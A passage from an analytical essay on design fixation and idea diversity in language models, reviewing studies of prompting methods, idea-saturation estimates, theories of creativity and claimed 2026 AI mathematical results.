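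which is its distance from the nearest default idea. An existing product can therefore score high if the control prompts didn't happen to produce it. For the purposes of this topic, the score is really a measure of escape from fixation. A second score, rarity, works the same way but compares an idea with everything the model produced for the same version of the brief under all 25 prompts.

### Surprising adjectives

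Adding an adjective raised novelty, and surprising and negative adjectives produced the most novel and rarest ideas. But the ideas within each list became more alike. For example, asking for a jealous irrigation system gives the model an unusual theme, but every idea in the list then has to relate to jealousy.

The novelty score exaggerates this benefit. It compares ideas for the jealous system with ideas for an ordinary one, so mentioning jealousy raises the distance even if the pipes and valves stay the same. Surprising adjectives also did no better on this score than merely atypical ones. The rise in rarity is stronger evidence, because the rarity score compares ideas only with others for the same adjective. But the scores don't measure whether an idea for a jealous irrigation system would be useful for watering a field.

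Product briefs led to the highest novelty and rarity, and service briefs scored lowest on every measure. On the eleven classic tasks, most models wrote more ideas than usual, but these were less novel. *IDEAFix* attributes this to the many published answers to such tasks in the training text. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the figures for the classic tasks come only from plain briefs, while the averages for the whole collection include the versions with adjectives, which score higher anyway.

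### Short requests and elaborate methods

The table summarises the results for the prompts across all five models. For methods with several wordings, it gives the lowest and highest averages.

| Method | Wordings | Ideas per list | Novelty | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 19–24 | 0.468–0.474 | 0.235–0.237 |
| Brainstorming | 3 | 15–30 | 0.476–0.498 | 0.235–0.268 |
| C-K theory | 4 | 10–11 | 0.472–0.496 | 0.247–0.265 |
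| TRIZ | 4 | 9–12 | 0.490–0.542 | 0.252–0.289 |
| Design thinking | 4 | 14–15 | 0.464–0.477 | 0.226–0.245 |
| Future scenarios | 3 | 10–11 | 0.495–0.513 | 0.249–0.256 |
| SCAMPER | 1 | 12 | 0.494 | 0.275 |
| New prompts for language models | 4 | 13–24 | 0.499–0.525 | 0.272–0.294 |

All four new prompts beat every C-K wording on both scores. They also beat SCAMPER on novelty, and two of them beat it on rarity. Two of the new prompts are only slightly longer than the controls. One asks the model to go beyond obvious answers and include wild, futuristic or playful directions. The other asks it to think outside the box, meaning outside conventional categories of ideas. The most successful brainstorming prompt also asks for bold, unconventional and even absurd solutions. *IDEAFix* suggests that such explicit requests help a model more than the steps of an elaborate method.

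The length of the lists supports this reading. A longer list gives each idea more close neighbours, which tends to lower its rarity. Yet the best new prompt reached the highest rarity, 0.294, with about 24 ideas per list, while the C-K prompts reached at most 0.265 with about ten. Compared with a control prompt that also produced about 24 ideas, the best new prompt raised rarity by 24% and novelty by 12%. The novelty figure may be slightly too high, because the set of default ideas is made up of the control prompts' ideas.

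TRIZ is the exception among the elaborate methods. One of its four wordings had the highest average novelty in the experiment, 0.542, though its lists had only nine ideas each. The best new prompt scored higher on the five most novel ideas in each list, 0.633 against 0.597, partly because its lists were longer. TRIZ may suit language models because its principles are short, general instructions that they can apply to almost any problem. But average novelty ranged from 0.490 to 0.542 across the four wordings, a larger difference than between several of the methods, so the results reflect the particular wordings as much as TRIZ itself.

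Design thinking hardly differed from the controls. The main text of *IDEAFix* reports that every method beat the controls, but its appendix shows no significant gain in novelty for SCAMPER or in rarity for design thinking. The methods may still be useful, since designers normally apply them over several rounds, adding knowledge and revising as they go, whereas each prompt had to describe the whole method and get its answer in one response. SCAMPER also starts from an existing product, so many of its ideas will be variants even when it works as intended.

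The gains count against Desdevises's prediction that requests for originality would fail, but they don't refute it. *IDEAFix* bases every score on embedding distance, and a request for wild ideas can change the vocabulary more than the solution. For example, a glow-in-the-dark cushion for the egg would score well for novelty, even though it protects the egg the same way an ordinary cushion does. Sorting the egg answers into the ten standard categories would be a stricter test, but *IDEAFix* doesn't do this. It also has no human ratings and doesn't measure whether an idea would work.

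Even with the better prompts, different models gave similar answers, much as *Artificial Hivemind* had found for general requests. The most frequent keywords in the ideas were mostly related to digital technology. The same default appeared in the fitness products, which had sensors and companion apps, and in the chair experiment, where one designer rejected all of GPT-4o's suggestions because they relied so much on smart or futuristic features. A prompt can move each model away from its usual answers but still move them all in a similar direction. Many human designers would also suggest an app, so without people's answers to the same briefs, it isn't clear how much of this similarity is specific to language models.

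### Whether designers inherit the fixation

A model's fixation matters less if the designer ignores its familiar suggestions, but in the chair experiment nearly all the designers copied GPT-4o's text into Midjourney, and only two edited it first. Some paid little attention to the text and judged only the final picture.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment on this question. In May 2023, 60 people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. All saw an example, a small robot with 14 features that the researchers later looked for in the sketches. A third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney V4.

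People with Midjourney copied more of the example than people without help. In the fitted statistical model, a typical sketch had about 24% of the robot's features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Both tools increased fixation by a similar amount, and the estimates are too uncertain to show which had the larger effect. Most of the effect seems to come from looking at pictures, whether or not AI generated them.

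The other measures support the same conclusion. People with either tool tended to produce fewer sketches, partly because they spent time searching or writing prompts, and their sketches were less varied. Image search reduced both the number and the variety of sketches more than Midjourney did. Midjourney lowered originality slightly more than image search, but the effect was only about three points on a 100-point scale.

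In many cases the designer was fixated before Midjourney produced any images, and Midjourney returned the same idea in a more polished form. Of the participants' 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the brief and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Human-like robots resembling the example appeared in 44% of Midjourney's images. The more features of the example an image set contained, the more the next sketch tended to contain (a correlation of 0.56).

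Other participants avoided copying the example but copied the generated images instead. One typed "goddess", sketched a woman's face from the results and then drew more faces much like it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their fixation score doesn't capture this, because a goddess shares few features with the example robot. The experiment may therefore underestimate Midjourney's total effect.

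Newer experiments are more favourable. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports on 192 students who designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. They first developed ideas, then turned one into a finished poster. Each student had an image generator for the first stage, the second, both or neither. Three professional designers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the work from 1 to 7.

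In the first stage, the generator raised novelty ratings by 1.3 points in one group and 0.8 in another. Both groups had the same tool at that point, so the difference shows how much such estimates vary. The gain was similar for design students and students of other subjects. But the two groups spent about eight and four minutes longer on ideas than the group without a generator, in a stage that lasted nine minutes on average.

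In the second stage, the generator continued to help students from other subjects, but design students who used it took 57% longer and their work was no more creative. The researchers attribute this to expertise, since trained designers have an established way of finishing a poster and the generator disrupts it. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer image generator again found that the tool helped with ideas but made finishing them slower.

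The poster and avatar experiments measured different things, so their results can both be right. In the avatar experiment, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features copied from an example and checked whether a person's sketches differed from one another. The poster raters judged each design separately, so their scores can rise even if everyone's posters become more alike. Ratings for visual complexity rose by about as much as those for novelty, which suggests that the raters may also have responded to how polished the generated images looked. The poster experiment is good evidence that a generator can improve one person's early work, but weaker evidence that it reduces fixation, although the researchers interpret it that way.

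*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) explains how a text model could pass its fixation on to its users. The model first offers typical ideas. Once a person has read them, those ideas come to mind more easily and block others the person might have thought of alone. The claim about readers relies on older research on human memory, and it implies that even someone who rejects every suggestion could end up with fewer ideas of their own. Personas and titles-first prompting can widen the range of the model's ideas, but they don't undo this effect on the reader.

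One remedy is to change what the designer sees. When design contests show the leading entries, the designs are better on average but less original than when those entries are hidden. De Freitas and colleagues describe a compromise in which a model makes variants of successful designs that keep the core elements but change the surface details. Designers can then learn what makes a design work without having one particular look to copy. *NexusAI* (2026) instead breaks a model's ideas into functional parts, describes the parts at several levels of abstraction and lets the user recombine them. In a test with 14 people, it improved exploration of possible designs compared with a baseline tool.

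Designers can also write down some ideas before opening a chatbot, so that the model's suggestions can't influence those ideas. In the experiment that Perttula and Liikkanen cite, late examples worked better than early ones, but none of the experiments above tested this order with a language model.

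## Minor variants and the count of distinct ideas

The length of a list is a poor guide to how many concepts it contains. A model can fill a page by reusing one template, such as an object with a sensor, a tracking function and an app, and changing one part at a time. The invented example below lists eight ideas a model might give for helping people drink enough water, sorted by working principle.

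| Working principle | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Measure how much a person drinks and remind them | A bottle with a flow sensor and an app; the same bottle for cyclists; a child's cup with a cartoon app; a mug that glows when it is time to drink; a carafe that tracks a whole office; a coaster that weighs the glass |
| Show a target for each hour | A bottle with times of day printed down the side |
| Make water more appealing | A lid that holds slices of fruit |

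Six of the eight ideas share a principle. The coaster arguably deserves its own row because it weighs the water instead of measuring the flow, which would make four principles rather than three. The template could supply far more than six items, since ten objects, five groups of users and four kinds of reminder give 200 combinations. Telling the model not to repeat itself doesn't prevent such variants, because a child's cup doesn't literally repeat a cyclist's bottle.

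### 200 research ideas out of 4,000

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, made an early count of this kind. Their agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed research projects about prompting language models on seven topics, such as factuality and coding. It wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas for each topic. The prompt contained ten retrieved papers, some example ideas, the titles of all the ideas so far, and an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

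Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Removing duplicates left only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch and the running total levelled off, so a longer run would have produced mostly repeats. Even so, expert reviewers rated the agent's top-ranked proposals as more novel than those of 49 researchers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the agent's ideas lost their lead in effectiveness once researchers carried them out.

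The figure of 200 may be somewhat low. All the ideas on a topic came from one narrow brief and followed the format of the examples, which makes any two of them more similar. The rule also counts an idea as a duplicate if it resembles an earlier duplicate. If the second idea resembles the first and the third resembles the second, both later ideas count as duplicates, even if the third has little in common with the first.

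In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) found a chain of student ideas that linked a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve, though raters had called each idea identical to the next. To avoid counting the two as one idea, they merged ideas only when every member of a group matched every other member.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested newer agents on a much larger scale, but measured average embedding distance instead of counting distinct ideas. They generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five agent designs and five models. The average distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for published papers. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the five models, with 0.518 for its ideas and 0.585 for published papers.

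The generated ideas also stayed closer to the five papers that each agent started from than later human papers did. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because each agent saw all five papers, while a later human paper had to cite only one of them. In one agent design, the instructions called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers but also the most alike of any design, so the instruction seems to have shifted the ideas as a group without making them more varied.

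*Doom Researching* (2026) describes a similar pattern in essays. Each additional essay by a model added fewer new ideas to the collection than each additional essay by a person, and the gap widened as the collections grew.

### The saturation model

Kornish and Ulrich also proposed a way to estimate how many distinct ideas a source would produce if it continued indefinitely. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch fish, mark them and put them back, and the more often they catch a marked fish again, the smaller their estimate of the population.

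Let $T$ be the total number of distinct ideas the source can produce, $n$ the number of ideas it has generated so far, and $u(n)$ the expected number of distinct ideas among them. If all $T$ ideas are equally likely, one draw misses a particular idea with probability $1 - 1/T$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with a probability of about $e^{-n/T}$. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

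$$u(n) = T\left(1 - e^{-n/T}\right).$$

At first nearly every idea is new, and the curve then levels off at $T$. Given $n$ and $u$, we can solve for $T$. In 2008, for example, 58 students proposed 290 products for college students, of which 271 were distinct. These counts give a total $T$ of about 2,100 (95% confidence interval 1,333 to 3,333).

For the research agent, $n$ is 4,000 and $u$ is about 200, so $T$ is also about 200. Under the model, the agent would have found 126 of these ideas in its first 200 attempts and 199 in its first 1,000. The remaining 3,000 attempts would have added about one more.

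That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all ideas are equally likely. Suppose the agent has 160 common ideas that make up 99% of the draws and 1,000 rare ones that make up the other 1%. After 4,000 draws it would have found all the common ideas and about 39 of the rare ones. The count and the formula's estimate of the total would again both be about 200, but the true total would be 1,160. A curve that has nearly levelled off can't rule this out. The rare ideas would be of little use to someone who only repeats the request, since one would turn up only about once in a hundred attempts, but a different prompt might make them common.

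Kornish and Ulrich tested the assumption of equal frequencies on their five sets of student ideas by using the observed frequencies instead. The estimates rose by only 4% to 10%. The assumption seems close enough for students working separately, but it may not be for a model that produces some ideas much more often than others.

The formula also assumes that each draw is independent, but the research agent could see its earlier titles and was told to avoid them. If that instruction had any effect, independent sessions would have produced even more repeats.

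### Using the estimate to compare prompts

In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) applied the formula to GPT-4. Their brief was close to the students': a physical product, costing less than about $50, for college students. They generated around 1,200 ideas in one session, with all the earlier ideas in context, and ran each of two prompts five times.

| Prompt | Repeated ideas | Estimated total |
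|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.8% | about 3,700 |
| Titles first | 11.7% | about 4,700 |

Titles-first prompting appears to give access to 1,000 more ideas, but this estimate is based on about 25 fewer repeats in a list of 1,200. The advantage also faded during the session, and after about 750 ideas, new ideas were roughly as close to their nearest predecessor with either prompt. If the prompts really gave access to totals of 3,700 and 4,700 ideas, the gap in repeat rates should still have been growing at that point.

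The ideas were also not equally likely. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. If there were 3,700 equally likely ideas, each would appear about 0.3 times on average. The estimates are more useful for ranking prompts than for predicting how many more distinct ideas GPT-4 can generate.

Meincke and colleagues also compared 35 prompts by average cosine similarity, where a lower score means more diversity. The plain request scored 0.377, titles-first prompting 0.255 and a set of student ideas 0.243. However, titles-first prompting ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model than the other prompts used. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a later version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.244 with a plain request, so much of the apparent gain may come from the newer model. The comparison of totals doesn't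 have this problem, because both prompts ran on the same model.

Most of the other prompts made little difference. Asking the model to act as Steve Jobs gave 0.368, and adding a *Harvard Business Review* article about brainstorming gave 0.387. The least diverse ideas (0.432) came from a prompt that listed five existing ideas and a table of how similar they were to one another.

### What counts as the same idea

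Si et al. and Meincke et al. both set the threshold for a duplicate at 0.8, but they used different embedding models. Their totals of 200 and 3,700 would therefore not be comparable even if the subjects were the same.

A similarity threshold separates variants from new concepts only roughly, as some pairs from the product study show. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion scored 0.74 and counted as two ideas, although they differ mainly in material. A hand-cranked phone charger and a ring binder with a built-in battery pack scored 0.69, although one generates electricity and the other stores it. A threshold of 0.7 would merge the cushions and keep the chargers apart, but the chargers would be only 0.01 below it, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other pairs.

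Human judgement doesn't remove the problem. Kornish and Ulrich asked raters to group identical ideas and similar ones, then counted the 290 student products in several ways. They don't give a total for the second row of the table, but their formula yields about 1,000. For the last two rows, they used the observed frequencies rather than assuming all frequencies were equal.

| Two ideas count as the same if | Distinct ideas among 290 | Estimated total |
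|---|---|---|
| at least 70% of raters call them identical | 271 | 2,115 |
| at least 50% of raters call them identical | 252 | about 1,000 |
| they meet the same specific need | 147 | 225 |
| they belong to the same general category | 88 | 103 |

Moving from the first rule to the second removes only 19 ideas from the count but halves the estimated total. When most ideas are distinct, the estimate depends on a small number of repeats, and a slightly looser rule can double that number. The research agent's result is less sensitive to this because it had so many repeats that the estimate equals the count. A different threshold would still change the count.

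None of the four rules sorts ideas by working principle, so a designer worried about variants would have to sort the ideas again with something like the variety tree.

### Generated concepts compared with people's

*Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (Ma, McComb and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3 with paid online workers on twelve engineering problems, including a milk frother and a device for folding towels, using 100 solutions from each source per problem. Two design experts rated a sample from three of the problems and found GPT-3's solutions more feasible and useful but less novel, though the experts' agreement with each other was only fair to moderate. After a few solutions, GPT-3 often repeated the same one with slightly different adjectives and features.

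Ma and colleagues measured the spread of each set by reducing the embeddings to three dimensions and calculating the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. They also varied the prompt by adding an adjective or by including one of the workers' solutions as an example.

| Source | Average volume |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.294 |
| GPT-3, plain request | 0.259 |
| GPT-3, asked for "unique" solutions | 0.266 |
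| GPT-3, asked for "diverse" solutions | 0.217 |
| GPT-3, given one example | 0.200 |
| GPT-3, asked for "novel" solutions | 0.186 |

The example made GPT-3's solutions more like the workers', but also less spread out in nine of the twelve problems. The largest drop, from 0.400 to 0.167, was for a measuring cup for blind people, one of the problems on which Jansson and Smith had shown that an example picture fixates students. GPT-3's behaviour resembles the students', but the volumes varied considerably between problems, and with the plain request GPT-3 covered a larger volume than the workers in four of the twelve.

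Volume is also a weak test for variants. It depends only on the outermost points, so adding fifty near-copies in the middle of a set leaves it unchanged. One bizarre solution can increase it considerably.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, which a journal accepted in July 2026, gives a fuller comparison, although its main experiment used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The researchers randomly selected 200 ideas from a 2021 course in which 50 MBA students had proposed products for college students. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas for the same brief and another 100 after being given six successful ideas from other students. On scales from 0 to 100, about 20 college-age people rated how likely they were to buy each product, and a separate panel rated how novel each idea seemed compared with products they had seen.

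| Source | Purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Novelty | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4 | 5 | 40.6 | 0.221 |
| GPT-4, no examples (100) | 46.4 | 15 | 36.7 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4, six examples (100) | 49.3 | 20 | 36.1 | 0.428 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 ideas that people most wanted to buy, and students supplied the other five. Having a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style made no clear difference to purchase intent, so better wording doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4's ideas were slightly less novel than the students', but the two sources produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. The loss of diversity was much larger than the loss of novelty. A narrow set can therefore contain excellent ideas, at least when raters judge each idea separately and the ideas don't have to be built.

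The six examples slightly increased the similarity among GPT-4's ideas, as the single example had done with GPT-3. They may also have raised purchase intent, though the difference could be due to chance. A newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model from January 2025, had the least diverse ideas of all the models tested because so many of its ideas were desk organizers.

Lengthening GPT-4o's list of ideas brought it only a little closer to the students' ideas. Going from 100 to 1,000 ideas reduced the average distance between a student idea and the nearest GPT-4o idea from 0.546 to 0.478, or by about an eighth. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell even less, from 0.762 to 0.711. The distances were still falling at 1,000 ideas, so an even longer list would have come closer.

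Ruling out the usual template increased diversity more than a plain request did. When each session was given a random constraint, such as that the product must fold flat enough to fit in an envelope or work without electricity, GPT-4o's diversity score rose from 0.679 to 0.735. Extreme but possible constraints, such as fitting inside a walnut shell, raised it further. Impossible ones, such as running on happiness, did no better than the ordinary constraints.

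### When variants are useful

Similar ideas aren't necessarily worse. Kornish and Ulrich tested whether products that resembled many others received lower ratings. In ten tests, they found a significant advantage five times and never found a significant disadvantage. The effect was tiny. Among the student products, each additional idea that met the same need was associated with a rating about 0.05 points higher on a ten-point scale.

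One explanation is that if many people separately think of the same need, many people probably have it. Repetition by a model is weaker evidence of demand, because thirty laundry hamper ideas from GPT-4 are samples from one distribution, not ideas from thirty students who each need a hamper. The model may have learned the idea from people who did want one, but the number of repeats also reflects the model's training and the prompt.

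Variants are most useful after a designer has chosen a concept. Gel and foam cushions share a purpose and a working principle, but they may differ in weight, price and how warm they feel after an hour, and a manufacturer has to choose one. A model can quickly list materials, fastenings, sizes and groups of users. The request should fix the working principle and name the feature to vary. Examples in the prompt also become useful, because the designer now wants similar ideas.

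Meincke and colleagues compare the search for a product to prospecting for gold. Searching near a good site can turn up a richer spot nearby, but not a better deposit in another valley. For the takeaway soup, a designer who has chosen a wax lining needs many variants, since the wax's melting point and thickness determine how long the soup stays hot. But the designer would learn little from forty kinds of wax before comparing wax with quicklime.

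## Whether language models are confined to variants of known concepts

A model that returns forty insulated cups may only tend to produce variants of known concepts, or it may be unable to produce anything else. Users can work around a tendency with better prompts and better ways of choosing among ideas. A limit would be more serious, because the model could then suggest a quicklime heater only if somebody had already described one. Several writers have argued that language models have such a limit, but they disagree about where it lies, and most of their arguments don't rule out ideas that are more than variants.

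### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) sorted new ideas by how people arrive at them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had linked only indirectly, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a national cuisine. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space, defined by mostly unstated rules. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of these rules, making previously impossible ideas possible. For example, chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not think of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was a ring, which opened up a new branch of chemistry.

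Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation. Even a trivial rule change allows something new, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Boden returned to the subject in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), where Alan Bundy replied with an example from rugby. A team that invents a tactic is exploring, while the board that changes the rules is transforming the game, but the board is also exploring a larger space of possible rules.

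In these terms, a variant is the result of modest exploration. Putting quicklime in a food can is a combination of familiar things, but it gives the can a working principle new to cans. A system capable only of combination and exploration could therefore still propose many ideas that aren't variants.

In the best-known application of Boden's scheme to language models, *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) concluded that the models "might at most express combinatorial or exploratory creativity", because training teaches a model to follow the distribution of existing text. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, they later applied the argument to agents, which run a model in a loop with tools and a memory. An agent can write itself a new tool, which in theory could take it outside the accepted conceptual space. But because a model of human language writes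 the tool, they expect it to fill a gap in the space without transforming it. They would look for transformational creativity in results such as a new programming paradigm or a novel non-Euclidean geometry.

The argument is weakest where it infers what a model's writing can contain from how the model writes. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that ordinary steps can add up to a creative combination, but they think a transformation needs at least one step that breaks a norm. Kekulé broke a norm of chemistry when he proposed that a chain of atoms closes into a ring, but a sentence stating that idea uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

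Boden noted that evolutionary programs could already transform their own rules by changing them at random, and thought the hard part was deciding which results to keep. In the art programs, a person made that choice. Boden also thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, because programs lacked the knowledge that lets people find an apt link between two things. Language models have much of that knowledge, so this obstacle has shrunk more than the problem of evaluation.

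Developers can even make a change of rules part of the procedure. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into operations for a language model, one of which alters the assumptions that define an acceptable solution. For the takeaway soup, a model might drop the assumption that the restaurant does the cooking and propose a delivery bag that cooks the soup. Finding out whether such an idea is good takes much longer than writing it down.

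### Adding a property in C-K theory

Armand Hatchuel and Benoît Weil's C-K theory makes a similar distinction for design. Knowledge (K) consists of statements that the designer can call true or false. A concept (C) describes an object that the designer can't yet call possible or impossible. The designer develops a concept by adding properties to it in one of two ways.

A restrictive partition adds a property that objects of that kind are already known to have. "A soup cup with a foam wall" narrows the choice of cups and leaves the idea of a cup as it was. An expansive partition adds a property that no known object of that kind has. "A soup cup that gets hotter as the customer walks" changes the idea of a cup, and the designer has to look for knowledge that would make such a cup possible, and that knowledge may not exist. As with novelty, whether a property is expansive depends on whose knowledge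 it is judged against.

Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, used this view of design to criticise the AI of the time. A designer starts with an empty set of alternatives, whereas a decision method ranks a given set. A learning algorithm fits a function to objects that already exist, and neither method creates a new type of object. Kazakçı contrasted them with Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined a human-powered flying machine centuries before engineers built the *Daedalus*.

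The criticism only partly applies to language models. Training fits a function to existing text, but sampling from that function produces descriptions that were never in the text, including those of impossible cups. A model can therefore make an expansive partition, at least in words. But Kazakçı's account also requires the designer to search for a way to build the object while redefining it, and a one-line idea in a list includes no such search.

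### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that next-token prediction itself limits creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the reasoning with the sentence "The cat sat on the …". "Mat" fits well but surprises nobody. "Red wrench" is surprising but makes little sense. Cropley scores creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty and treats the two as opposites. If a token with probability $p$ has effectiveness $p$ and novelty $1-p$, its score is

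$$p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The maximum of 0.25 occurs at $p = 0.5$. Cropley places this value at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley said that a skilled writer or designer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but a language model never will.

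The algebra is right, but the ceiling comes entirely from the definitions, because any two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. The same definitions would put the same ceiling on a novelist, whose next word also has some probability given the words before it. Comparing models with people would require human scores calculated the same way, but ratings of amateur and professional work aren't probabilities of words.

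The larger problem is that the probability of a word doesn't measure the effectiveness of an idea. "Quicklime" is an improbable word in a sentence about soup, but adding quicklime to water still heats it. The score also depends on whether it is calculated for each token or for the whole idea. Suppose an idea has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. Scored token by token, it counts as effective and rather dull. The whole idea has a probability of about 0.000014, so it counts as extremely novel and almost useless. Nearly every answer of that length would be scored the same way as a whole, whether it was good or bad.

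Low probability is an unreliable sign of novelty too. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) rejects it as a measure for agents because the probability depends on what an agent currently has in memory. If an agent tries an approach, loses the record of it and later returns to it, the approach looks surprising the second time.

More original ideas tend to be less useful, but the relationship is weaker than Cropley assumes. Cropley's definitions imply a correlation of −1 between originality and usefulness, while *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a correlation of −0.49 between ratings of the two on a standard test of unusual uses for objects. Many ideas could therefore still score well on both, which is what a designer is looking for.

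As Dolan notes, the argument also assumes that the program takes the most probable token each time or samples in a simple way. It doesn't cover a system that generates many candidates, tests them and keeps the best. If one candidate in a thousand is both unusual and workable, a single draw has a 0.1% chance of producing one, but 5,000 independent draws have about a 99% chance of producing at least one. James Lei, a company chief executive quoted in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, defines creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose".

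Selection works only if the model is likely enough to produce a good idea and the system has a test that can identify it. A good idea is less likely to turn up after training has concentrated the model's probability on outputs that were already likely.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians have such a test in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Open problems also avoid the usual difficulty of proving that an idea is new, because a model can't have copied the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved. *Creative Priming* notes that novelty in all of human history is nearly impossible to confirm, except for known unsolved problems whose solutions people can verify.

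On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it a crazy recursive construction.

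A code in this field is a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, two known constructions, but suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. This was a first impression on the evening of the release, and Moshkovitz needed help from AI to read the paper because it was so badly written, but few people were better placed to recognise a variant of a known code.

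Other results also went against what a model would learn from expert opinion. OpenAI found a way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, using a completely different approach from the one that gave the previous exponent of about 2.37. In November it proved that 9/4 is the best possible exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2.

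These results refute the claim that a language model can never produce something both original and effective. A defender of Cropley's ceiling could reply that a theorem-proving system does more than sample a single answer. But then the ceiling applies only to one way of using a model, and it doesn't support Cropley's conclusion that expert-level creativity needs a new architecture.

The claim about transformational creativity is harder to refute. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as exploratory because it obeyed the game's rules. Its examples of transformation are on the scale of relativity and the shift to sun-centred astronomy. The new code likewise obeys the ordinary rules of proof. It may have transformed the smaller field of approximation problems, though on Boden's account that is a matter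 of judgement.

People also chose the problem, so the proof of Khot's conjecture is no evidence that a model would have proposed the conjecture, though it is strong evidence that a model can find an unfamiliar construction. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

### Design without a proof checker

Product concepts have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. This is a serious limitation because a proof checker can handle far more material than people can. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. No design team could examine candidate products on that scale.

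Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading agents wrote. The tests covered research rather than products, but a similar gap seems likely in early design, which also involves deciding what is worth making.

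Some parts of a design are easier to check. An engineer can calculate how hot the soup will be after an hour, and a program could do the same for thousands of cups. Boden pointed out that scientists can often state their criteria clearly enough for a program to apply them, as when they design new drug molecules. In the early 1980s, an AI program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent, which requires an invention that isn't obvious to a skilled person.

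Generating and testing should therefore work best where calculation can check most of what matters. Calculation can't show, for example, whether customers want to carry quicklime next to their lunch. A design that passes its tests also isn't necessarily new, unlike a proof of an open conjecture.

### Models kept ignorant of a field

If knowing the usual solution keeps a model from finding others, removing that knowledge might help. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) built "naive" models, which know little or nothing about one subject but are otherwise as capable as other models of their size. The four subjects were dental hygiene, vaccination, backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how to adjust a neural network) and neuroevolution (improving neural networks by a process like natural selection).

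To make the naive models with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), they removed every training text that matched a filter for the subject and trained from scratch. This would have cost too much at seven billion parameters, so they instead trained an existing base model on filtered instructions for longer than usual, until it had forgotten much of the subject.

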